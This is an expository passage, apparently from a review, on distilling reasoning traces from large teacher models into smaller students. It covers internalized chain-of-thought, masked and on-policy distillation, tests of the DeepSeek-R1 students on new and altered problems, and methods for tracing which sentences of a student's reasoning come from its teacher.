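Gradually removing the reasoning steps closed 13 points of Mistral's 30-point gap but only 3 points of Phi-3's 46-point gap. Multiplication uses the same steps in the same order every time, while the steps in word problems vary, and a student probably has more trouble learning to do without steps that are hard to predict.

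Competition mathematics varies even more. Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, distilled the long traces of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, into a 7-billion-parameter student and found that gradual shortening brought little benefit. When they cut off the student's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, it wrote a longer solution afterwards, which used up much of the saving. The best short target was the text the teacher writes after it finishes reasoning. This text usually presents a cleaned-up solution, so a student that copies it still writes out some of the working before its final answer.

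### Graphs that need more colours

In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati proposed hiding different amounts of a teacher's trace from a small student and testing the student on unfamiliar problems. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of this kind with Qwen3, a family of open models that can run in either a thinking mode, with a long trace, or a non-thinking mode. The same model was the teacher in thinking mode and the student in non-thinking mode.

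One of their tasks was graph colouring. The model receives ten points, a list of the lines between them and a set of colours, and has to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. The training graphs had 18 lines and needed three or four colours, while the harder test graphs had 30 lines and needed six.

In one set of experiments the students learned from the teacher's text in the ordinary way, and only the share of the trace in that text varied. For the 4-billion-parameter model the results were:

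| Training text | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs | Harder graphs, built differently | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Last 30% of the trace, then answer | 94.2% | 52.7% | 72.1% | 68.5% |
| Full trace, then answer | 95.4% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| (Teacher, for comparison) | 91.9% | 45.4% | 62.1% | 94.2% |

The direct-answer student's drop in accuracy on harder graphs is the clearest evidence in these experiments that training on conclusions alone produces something close to caching. On familiar graphs, the direct-answer student was less than 7 points behind the trace student. On the harder graphs, it kept about an eighth of its accuracy, while the trace student kept well over half and the teacher about half.

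The direct-answer student had not only memorised answers, because the test graphs, though of a familiar kind, were new to it, and a random colouring would satisfy all 18 lines less than 1% of the time. An answer lists the points one after another, so the student could use the colours it had already assigned when choosing the next. It may have learned a rule such as "use a colour that no neighbour has yet", which often succeeds when there are few lines but leads to dead ends when there are many. A reasoning trace leaves room to backtrack from a dead end. The score of zero on school mathematics has a different cause, since this student lost the ability to stop and kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

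Kalwar and colleagues' own method is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher reads the first part of its trace, z₁ to zₛ, before it scores the student's response y. The student sees only the question:

L = Σₜ Σₖ p(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log [ p(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(k | x, z₁ … zₛ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The student can match the teacher only by behaving as if it had already done the reasoning in z. When the teacher was given its whole trace, the student learned to answer the graph problems in about 70 tokens, and even on familiar graphs its score fell from 29.2% before training to 11.5%. When the teacher was given 70% of the trace, the student scored 97.5% on familiar graphs and 79.5% on the harder ones, far above the teacher.

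Kalwar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the student has internalized the hidden part. Its traces do seem to start in the middle of an argument. But the student wrote about 3,300 tokens per familiar graph, twice as many as the untrained model in the same mode, so much of the improvement may come from writing more. It also wrote 53% as many tokens as the teacher, although only 30% of the trace remained to be written. On school mathematics, a student whose teacher had read none of its trace in advance wrote fewer than half as many tokens as the teacher, so a shorter trace doesn't prove that the student has internalized the rest.

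When the teacher had read its whole reasoning trace, the student's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 86.1% to 91.4%. The student still wrote about 300 tokens per problem, enough for a short worked solution. On AIME, a much harder competition, it scored 17.8%, compared with 18.9% before training and 61.1% for the teacher. Training improved the student on problems like those it trained on but did not give it the teacher's ability to solve harder ones.

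### Students that started thinking again

In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty reasoning block before the model's response, so that the model goes straight to the solution. The model can still reason in the solution itself. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that such reasoning explains most of an apparent gain in direct answering.

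Adhinarta and colleagues studied on-policy distillation between two copies of the same Qwen3 model, with the student in non-thinking mode. The teacher is normally in thinking mode and has also read a correct solution to the problem. Earlier work assumed that the student learned from the teacher's access to the solution. To separate the effects of thinking and the solution, they switched the teacher's thinking on or off and gave it the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. They then tested the 8-billion-parameter students in non-thinking mode on three mathematics competitions. The untrained model averaged 19.3%.

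| What the teacher had read | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher in non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| A different problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The correct solution made no useful difference, and the teacher's thinking mode accounted for almost all of the gain by teaching students to reason even in non-thinking mode. Before training, the model wrote about 3,600 tokens per problem in non-thinking mode and 18,300 in thinking mode. Students of a thinking teacher wrote between 9,800 and 15,500 tokens in non-thinking mode. In 25% to 40% of their responses, they also wrote the marker that ends a reasoning block, although the software had already closed that block. In these responses, they reasoned in the first person, reached an answer, wrote the marker and then set out a clean solution, as they would in thinking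 mode. In a 4-billion-parameter student, up to 70% of responses contained the marker. The untrained models never produced it in non-thinking mode.

So the students had learned to reason at length where they were supposed to answer directly. Their scores in non-thinking mode, taken alone, would have wrongly suggested that the reasoning had moved into the network. Measuring response length is an easy way to check such claims. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained passes this check with its 4-token verdicts, as does the multiplication model, which writes only the product, but the graph-colouring students with the best scores fail it.

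### Answers and traces from the same teacher

To compare the two kinds of training fairly, one needs students that differ only in what they copy. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had a Qwen3 teacher with 235 billion parameters respond to 1.3 million prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. They trained students of five sizes on each set:

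| Students' size (billions of parameters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics, taught answers | 17.7% | 24.1% | 39.9% | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| Open-ended mathematics, taught traces | 22.4% | 43.7% | 55.4% | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| General multiple choice, taught answers | 49.6% | 65.2% | 72.0% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| General multiple choice, taught traces | 43.5% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 84.2% | 90.4% |

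On open-ended mathematics, a trace student with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than an answer student with 14 billion. Traces helped less on multiple-choice questions, where they made the smallest student worse. This fits the earlier finding that small students often do better on commonsense questions when they answer first. Small students also wrote long, unproductive traces. At every size, traces that ended in a wrong answer were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those that ended in a right one.

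Traces were 5 to 20 times longer than answers, so Boizard and colleagues also compared students that had used the same amount of computation. Answer students then did better on most tasks, because the computation saved by leaving out traces can be used for a larger model. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter answer student matched a 3-billion-parameter trace student while using a fifth of the training computation. Traces were worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with about 7 billion parameters or more.

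The teacher wrote these answers with its reasoning mode off, so the trace students had better conclusions to copy as well as the reasoning steps. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, reason about every question. One student copied only what the teacher wrote after reasoning, while another copied the reasoning too. Both students started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 29.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The answer student reached 34.0% with about 320 tokens per question, and the trace student reached 37.6% with about 8,700. Copying the conclusions alone therefore gave more than half of the improvement with about a twenty-seventh of the text. The 3.6-point gap between the students amounts to about seven questions, and the test measures knowledge as well as reasoning.

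Neither student could change its approach on request. When Li and colleagues told the answer student to think carefully, it wrote only about 540 tokens and scored 32.4%. When they told the trace student to answer directly, it still wrote about 5,100 tokens.

Training on a mixture of reasoning traces and bare answers produced a student that could reason or answer directly. It learned full traces for questions that seemed hard because DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed on them, and bare answers for the rest. The student scored 38.9% when told to think and 34.5% when told not to. The lower score took about 800 tokens and was barely better than that of the student trained without traces. Boizard and colleagues had more success on mathematics. When traces made up a quarter to a half of the mixture, their students became more accurate than students trained only on answers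 and kept their responses short. When traces made up more than half, the students began writing long traces for everything.

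## The DeepSeek-R1 students on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A student that writes out its reasoning can do more computation than it could in a single pass. But it may have learned to write text that only looks like reasoning, as the maze student does when it repeats "the door is locked" without checking the lock. The best-known students trained on reasoning traces are six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with their teacher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can download them, so other researchers have tested them on tasks DeepSeek did not train them for.

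### How DeepSeek made the students

R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempted each problem 16 times, and each attempt i earned a reward rᵢ, mostly for a correct final answer. Training then made an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

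If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1 each, while the rest earn 0, a right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reasoned, so a habit such as checking results becomes more common only if it leads to more right answers.

Instead of putting the students through this process, DeepSeek gave them 804,745 examples to copy, about 4.3 billion tokens in all. About 600,000 of these came from an intermediate version of R1, which wrote several responses to each problem. DeepSeek kept only the correct responses and threw out those that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 examples cover writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and many come from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Mathematics makes up 49% of the collection, programming 26%, general tasks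 22%, and logic puzzles and science questions about 1.3% each.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on this collection for two or three passes, using the usual loss for students trained on traces. It left out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do alone, although it expected that step to improve the students substantially.

One of the training examples comes down to finding a positive whole number n for which √(n⁴ + 17²) is also whole. In the trace, the teacher considers a geometric picture, switches to calculus, then factors 17² as 1 × 289 and finds n = 12. It checks that 12⁴ + 17² = 145² before answering. A student trained on such traces does much the same with a new problem, often writing thousands of tokens before it answers. It can't be recalling a stored response, because most of those tokens depend on the numbers in the problem. But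 it could still have memorized the plan it follows, or the habit of writing "let me verify", without learning when they help.

### Scores on mathematics, science and programming

DeepSeek tested the students on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 difficult problems for high schoolers, and on four other benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 easier competition problems, GPQA-Diamond has the science questions described earlier, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test programming.

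| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
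| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| R1, the teacher (671 billion) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |

GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not write long traces, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, less than a third of the smallest student's score.

The AIME figures are averages over 64 attempts at each problem. When DeepSeek took each model's most common answer, the 7-billion-parameter student got 25 of the 30 problems right and R1 got 26. So most of the student's 24-point deficit on single attempts came from solving problems less reliably, not from being unable to solve them.

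DeepSeek also trained R1 itself on this collection, before a final round of reinforcement learning. At that stage R1 scored 78.1% on AIME 2024. Different models trained on the same examples therefore scored from 28.9% to 78.1%, so the students trail R1 more because of their size and earlier training than because of anything missing from the traces.

DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student. For small models, distilling from a strong teacher worked better and took less compute.

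*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether distillation extends what a model can solve or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. It gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. The paper concludes that distillation gave the student new patterns of reasoning, while reinforcement learning on the same starting model did not.

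A student can learn new patterns from little data. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, improved a model notably with fewer than 920 examples. Their student tried more than one approach and commented on its own progress more often than the starting model did. A set that small can't teach much mathematics, but it may be enough to teach a general way of working, which the student combines with what it already knows.

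### New contests and altered problems

DeepSeek took the mathematics problems for its training collection only from contests before 2023, so the collection did not include the AIME 2024 problems. But the Qwen models came out in September 2024, and their pre-training data may have included those problems or discussions of them. AIME 2025 took place after DeepSeek released the students.

R1 scored 75% on AIME 2025, about five points lower than on AIME 2024. DeepSeek did not report its students' results on the 2025 contest. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), a student of a different teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, had a larger drop, from 84.3% on AIME 2024 to 72.2% on AIME 2025. This may not mean that students handle new problems worse than R1 does, because a controlled experiment points to another explanation.

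Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct reasoning traces from a larger Qwen3 model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no traces to imitate. The imitation-trained model scored 52.0% on AIME 2024 and 37.0% on AIME 2025, the reinforcement-learning model scored 55.7% and 38.0%, and the starting model scored 13.0% and 9.3%. Each kept about 70% of its 2024 score. Imitation can't be the cause of this shared drop, because two of the three models weren't trained to imitate traces. The 2025 problems may have been harder for these models, or all three may have benefited from 2024 problems in their pre-training data.

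Researchers can also alter the problems. In the example with √(n⁴ + 17²), changing 17 to 13 leaves the method the same until the last step, which gives n² = 84. Since 84 is not a perfect square, the problem now has no solution. A student that follows the usual steps and expects a whole number may invent an answer, while one that keeps track of the goal should notice that none exists.

Several benchmarks alter problems in this way. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaces the numbers in contest problems with symbols and generates several versions of each problem, including 126 versions of 24 AIME 2024 problems. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes small edits to hard problems so that the original method no longer works. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) rewords olympiad problems, adds irrelevant details or makes the problems unsolvable, and finds that such changes still disrupt frontier models. A student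 that fails on altered problems may therefore share this weakness with much stronger models.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite AIME 2024 problems to make them harder for other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model for the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, solved five of the 30 original problems and one of the rewritten ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode, a later reasoning model from R1's developer, went from 28 to 25. On an easier contest with 40 problems, the Qwen model fell from 24 to 13, while the DeepSeek model solved all 40 in both versions.

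The 7-billion-parameter student would lose most of its score on the rewritten problems if it still had its starting model's weakness, but little if it had become as robust as a strong reasoning model. But Li, Xu and colleagues tested neither R1 nor its students. Many of their rewrites also add steps or constraints, so a model's score can drop because the new problems are harder rather than because it had memorized the old ones.

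The graph-colouring experiment described earlier did include the teacher, which lost somewhat more of its accuracy on the harder graphs than its trace student did. Distillation passed the teacher's difficulty with larger puzzles on to the student but did not make it worse.

### Formulas for a program's slowest run

The strongest evidence against the R1 students comes from a task very different from their training material. In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe the inputs that make a program run longest.

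One of the programs is a version of QuickSort, a common sorting method. This version is slowest when the list is already in order, so the correct formula for three numbers a, b and c is "a ≤ b and a ≤ c and b ≤ c". The model is given the formulas for several small inputs, such as lists of three and five numbers, and has to write the formula for a larger one, up to size 30. It has to use SMT-LIB, a strict notation for programs that solve logical formulas.

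One of those programs, Z3, then checks whether the answer is logically equivalent to the correct formula, so the two need not match word for word. In the style of the examples, the formula for 30 numbers contains 435 comparisons, one for each pair. A model that understood the rule could use just 29 comparisons to require that each number be no larger than the next.

The test contains 671 questions about 20 programs, and each model took it three times. Koh and colleagues compared the R1 students with Qwen models of the same size that had gone through Qwen's own training in following instructions:

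| Size (billions of parameters) | R1 student | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17.1% | 23.2% |
| 14 | 36.1% | 46.6% |
| 32 | 50.8% | 69.9% |

At every size, the student scored lower than the Qwen model. The gap isn't due to chance, since the best of the student's three runs was always below the Qwen model's worst. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.4%, so a reasoning model can do the task.

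Koh and colleagues attribute the result to the training data. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did not focus on such formulas, so the 800,000 examples taught the students little about writing them. They also suggest that plain distillation tends to make a student imitate the surface of its teacher's output without developing general symbolic skills.

Missing examples can explain why the students gained nothing on this task, but not why they did worse than the Qwen models, unless those models had been trained on something similar. The more likely reason is that the two groups were trained differently. DeepSeek started its Qwen students from base models, before any instruction tuning, so the 32-billion-parameter student may never have acquired the skill, rather than losing it. The comparison at 7 billion parameters is even less direct, because that student started from a model specialized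 in mathematics, while the Qwen model it was compared with was a general one.

The model must also format its answer exactly, putting the complete formula between two markers without commentary, and a single missing bracket counts as a failure. DeepSeek reports that R1 is weaker than existing models at structured output and that worked examples in the prompt consistently lower its performance. The students may well have inherited both weaknesses, and the prompts in this test consist largely of example formulas.

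Some evidence suggests that much of the difficulty is in writing out the formula. In preliminary work, Koh and colleagues let models write a short Python program that produces the formula instead. GPT-4 then scored above 90%, whereas the newer GPT-4o had scored only 35.8% when writing the formulas directly. If the R1 students improved as much with this change, it would mean they could already work out the pattern.

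Koh and colleagues did not test R1 either, so their results don't show whether the students copied a weakness of R1 or failed to learn one of its skills from the traces. Testing the original base models would show whether distillation damaged any abilities they already had.

Koh and colleagues' own model shows how much training on the task matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from Z3, on 17,700 formulas of the same type as the test formulas but from different programs. It scored 41.1%, against 9.8% for the instruction-tuned model of that size. They present this as a sign that feedback produces more transferable procedures than imitation does, but the task was no longer unfamiliar to their model after this training.

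### Logic puzzles, everyday judgments and the length of a trace

If the students learned only the surface of R1's reasoning, they should not improve on other kinds of puzzle. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested R1, all six students and six instruction-tuned models on tasks psychologists had already given to people. In the relational tasks, the model must work out what follows from facts such as "Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Cem". In the intuitive tasks, it reads a description of an everyday event and answers a question about its cause.

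| Model | Syllogisms | Relational problems | Intuitive problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 100.0% | 94.2% | 88.9% |
| 70-billion Llama student | 100.0% | 94.2% | 85.4% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, 70 billion | 96.9% | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 32-billion Qwen student | 100.0% | 95.3% | 77.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen, 32 billion | 96.9% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| 7-billion Qwen student | 100.0% | 89.5% | 52.8% |
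| Instruction-tuned Qwen, 7 billion | 84.4% | 66.3% | 53.5% |

The Qwen students beat their instruction-tuned counterparts on relational problems by as much as 23 points, and the larger ones matched R1. Logic puzzles made up only 1.3% of their training examples, so some of the skill probably came from the mathematics and programming traces. On intuitive problems, the 32-billion-parameter student was 11 points behind R1. It was also behind its counterpart by five questions out of 144, which may be chance. These problems depend on knowledge of everyday life, which a long trace cannot supply if the model lacks it.

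The Llama comparison at 70 billion parameters is the cleanest because DeepSeek started that student from the same instruction-tuned model shown in the table. Distillation did not lower its accuracy on any of the three tasks.

Hu and colleagues were more interested in the length of the traces. A good reasoner should spend more effort on harder problems. R1 does so on mathematics: in *DeepSeek-R1*, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. As a measure of difficulty, Hu and colleagues used the time people needed for each problem, and correlated it with the length of each model's reasoning:

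r = correlation( log tokens, log human response time )

The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.34 for the students. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning but not how R1 adjusts its reasoning to the problem. Training had favored R1's long traces because they led to right answers, whereas a student learns to imitate useless and decisive steps equally.

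They also propose a "linear inflation law", by which the students' responses are about 2.44 times as long as their counterparts', however hard the problem is. A uniform increase can't have lowered the correlation, because multiplying every trace length by 2.44 would raise the log of each length by the same amount and leave the correlation at 0.53. The students' trace lengths must have changed unevenly from problem to problem, which the law doesn't show because it is based on averages.

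The unevenness may come partly from how Hu and colleagues ran the models. They always took the most probable next token, which DeepSeek avoided because it makes reasoning models repeat themselves more often. A student caught in a loop would write a very long trace for an easy problem. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a score describes the whole setup, including the prompt and the token selection method, not just the model. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek's recommended settings would show how much of the result remains. However, R1 kept its high correlation under the same conditions, so the students are at least more fragile than their teacher.

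### What mathematical traces do to other abilities

The R1 students learned from a broad collection, which makes it hard to say what their mathematics traces did for other tasks. Huan and colleagues can say more about this, because their two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base trained only on mathematics and differed only in the method of training:

| Task | Starting model | Copied traces | Reinforcement learning |
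|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Questions about plans and actions | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Recognizing made-up facts | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both methods taught mathematics, but copying traces damaged several other abilities, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved them.

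The planning questions would be the most relevant to means-ends reasoning, and the trace student improved on them by 58 points. But these are multiple-choice questions, and the starting model scored only 10.7%, so low that it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Huan and colleagues also trained a student on responses that the teacher wrote without thinking first, and it reached 69.3%, so the improvement didn't depend on long reasoning traces. It may mostly reflect learning to state an answer.

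The worst losses have a similar explanation. Recognizing made-up facts is a choice between two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A student that scores 2.3% has almost stopped answering in the expected form, rather than lost its knowledge. Huan and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in which they asked the models to write an email resigning from a job, with a title in special brackets. The trace student's response was full of words such as "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" that the starting model would not have favoured at those points. 158 of its tokens had a different rank among the starting model's choices, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The student had learned to deliberate out of habit, even when there was nothing to work out.

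It is less certain that imitation itself caused the losses. The trace student's learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, was fifty times that of the other copy, and larger changes can erase more of what a model had learned. Huan and colleagues also didn't report how the teacher performed on these tasks. The teacher is a general-purpose model, so it probably doesn't have such severe losses.

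They also examined more than 20 published models, including the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, which they compared with its true starting model. For each, they calculated a transferability index,

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The R1 student's index was 33.4 for other reasoning tasks, such as science and programming. So if its mathematics scores had doubled, its scores on these tasks would have risen by about a third. For tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, its index was −3.1, a very small loss, compared with −28 to −166 for other trace students of that size.

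DeepSeek's mixture of data may have protected its student, since more than a fifth of the examples were general. The student also had fewer skills to lose, because it started from a base model, while the other students started from instruction-tuned models. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee broad transfer either. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained that way had an index of only 10.0 for other reasoning tasks, less than a third of the R1 student's.

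### The students beside later models

The R1 students were remarkable for their size in January 2025, but other small models soon overtook them on mathematics. By May 2025, the student of AM-Thinking-v1 scored 84.3% on AIME 2024, almost 12 points above the best R1 student. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, solved 25 of the 30 problems on a single attempt. The strongest model in those tests solved all 30, so the contest is no longer useful for ranking leading models.

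The training method has changed less than the students' scores. In 2026 researchers still fine-tune students on text from stronger models, though they now try to fix the method's known defects. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) points out that a few responses to each question cover only part of what the teacher might have written, and that some of the teacher's text misleads the student. Other researchers use on-policy distillation.

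*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also uses newer teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. It asks them for short solutions and then has them expand those solutions, so the method works even when a teacher's private reasoning is hidden. A student trained this way copies an explanation written for readers, whereas the R1 students were trained on the false starts and checks that led their teacher to its answer.

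## Tracing which parts of a student's reasoning come from the teacher

A student that checks its work on a new problem may have learned to do so from its teacher, or it may have already done so before distillation, and its score doesn't show which. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, proposed a way to trace each sentence of a student's solution to its most likely source.

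### Three probabilities for each sentence

Liu and colleagues let the distilled student finish its solution alone, then feed the solution to the teacher, the distilled student, and the starting model (the student before distillation). For each sentence, they calculate how likely each model would have been to write it, given the problem and everything before it. Another approach would be to stop the student after every sentence, have the teacher continue from the same point, and compare the two continuations. But a solution can contain hundreds of sentences, and it is hard to judge whether two differently worded sentences serve the same purpose.

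The teacher and student may divide text into different tokens, so the comparison uses whole sentences. If a model gives the m tokens of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the probability of the sentence is their geometric mean:

p = exp( (1/m) Σₖ log pₖ )

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.42. Without the root, the result would be 0.07, and long sentences would look improbable just because they are long.

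Write T, S and D for the sentence's probability under the teacher, the starting model and the distilled student. The method applies four rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

- Shared: T, S and D all lie within α of one another.
- Teacher: T is higher than S by more than β.
- Student: S is higher than T by more than β.
- Boosted: everything else. T and S are close, but D differs from them, usually because distillation has raised it.

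Liu and colleagues set α to 0.1, after asking ten people which differences looked negligible on a plot. They chose β separately for each model and test, between 0.1 and 0.2, so that the categories overlapped as little as possible. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.15, some invented probabilities would lead to these classifications:

| Sentence in the student's solution | Teacher | Starting model | Distilled student | Category |
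|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First, let me work out what the question asks." | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Teacher |
| "17² is 289." | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | Shared |
| "Wait, let me check that." | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Boosted |
| "Hence n = 12." | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Student |

A teacher sentence is one that the teacher was clearly more likely to generate than the starting model was, though the starting model might still have done so occasionally.

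### Teacher sentences on new problems

Liu and colleagues traced three students: the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of R1, and LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on only 800 examples. Each student attempted every AIME 2024 problem 16 times and every GPQA-Diamond question 8 times.

Averaged over positions in the solution, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the sentences, so the students did not revert to their old way of writing on new problems. Teacher sentences were especially common near the beginning, where the student analyses the problem and plans. Formatting explains part of this, because the starting model has not learned the marker that opens a reasoning block, but that effect fades after a few sentences.

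Another pattern is misleading. After the 7-billion-parameter student had written about 4,000 tokens, its sentences quickly became teacher sentences. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can only handle about 4,000 tokens, so past that point it likely gives a low probability to any sentence. The other two students, whose starting models handle longer texts, did not show this pattern.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method with a false teacher, tracing the sentences of a student distilled from R1 as if OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had taught it. Teacher sentences then became the rarest category, so the method seems to detect something particular to R1, not just what any strong reasoning model would write.

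In the two smaller students, correct solutions contained more teacher sentences and fewer boosted sentences than incorrect ones. In LIMO-v2, correct solutions had more teacher sentences early on and more boosted sentences later. Liu and colleagues infer that distillation also strengthens patterns the starting model already had, and that these patterns help a large student more than a small one. But LIMO-v2 is the only large student in the comparison, and its training data also differed from the others'.

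These are correlations, and problem difficulty could explain them. An easy problem makes a correct answer more likely and may also lead the student to write more like its teacher. A sentence the teacher would probably write is also not necessarily one the student uses to reach its answer. In the maze, "the door is locked, so the key comes first" would count as a teacher sentence whether the student had checked the lock or was only repeating learned wording.

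Liu and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect when they used the method to select training data. For each question, they took several solutions by the same teacher and trained the student on the one with the most teacher sentences. This raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 points over random selection, depending on the models. In one experiment, accuracy was 56.2% with random selection, 58.7% with this method, and 57.9% with the longest solution. Most of the gain in that experiment may therefore come from training on longer solutions, which contain more sentences of every kind.

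### Whether the starting model already had the skills

Boosted sentences suggest that distillation partly brings out what a model could already do. Liu and colleagues found some checking and changes of approach even in the student sentences, which are more typical of the starting model. Other researchers have looked for the same skills in the models' internal activity.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared three R1 students with their starting models. They trained a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the activity of two models into a shared set of simple features. Most of its 32,768 features were about equally strong in both models. A few belonged almost entirely to the student, including some that became active when it doubted a step or verified a result. Switching off the features most active at words like "Wait" made the student much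 less likely to produce those words but hardly changed the starting model. Strengthening a single feature could make a student check its answer to "What is 5-1?" again and again.

However, a feature that accompanies the word "Wait" may have little to do with noticing mistakes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested candidate reasoning features from a closely related tool. Depending on the model and data, between 45% and 90% of the features became active when they inserted a few words typical of reasoning into text that contained none. Baek and Tegmark used such words to select the features they switched off, so those features may produce the words rather than detect errors.

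Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether a starting model could reason well if it received help only with timing. They let the starting model write the solution and ran the reasoning model alongside it. Wherever the two would have chosen different tokens, they identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, such as verifying a result. They then pushed the starting model's activity in a direction that induces that kind of step. If the starting model already has the skills, this hybrid should close most of the gap:

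share recovered = (hybrid score − starting score) / (reasoning model's score − starting score)

Two of the reasoning models were trained from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 61% on MATH-500. One was trained by reinforcement learning and scored 95.8%. Its hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering 60% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The other was the 32-billion-parameter R1 student, which scored 97.5%, but its hybrid scored only 66.4%, recovering 15% of the gap. Across three mathematics tests, the average recovery was 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four R1 students and QwQ-32B, a model trained partly on reasoning traces.

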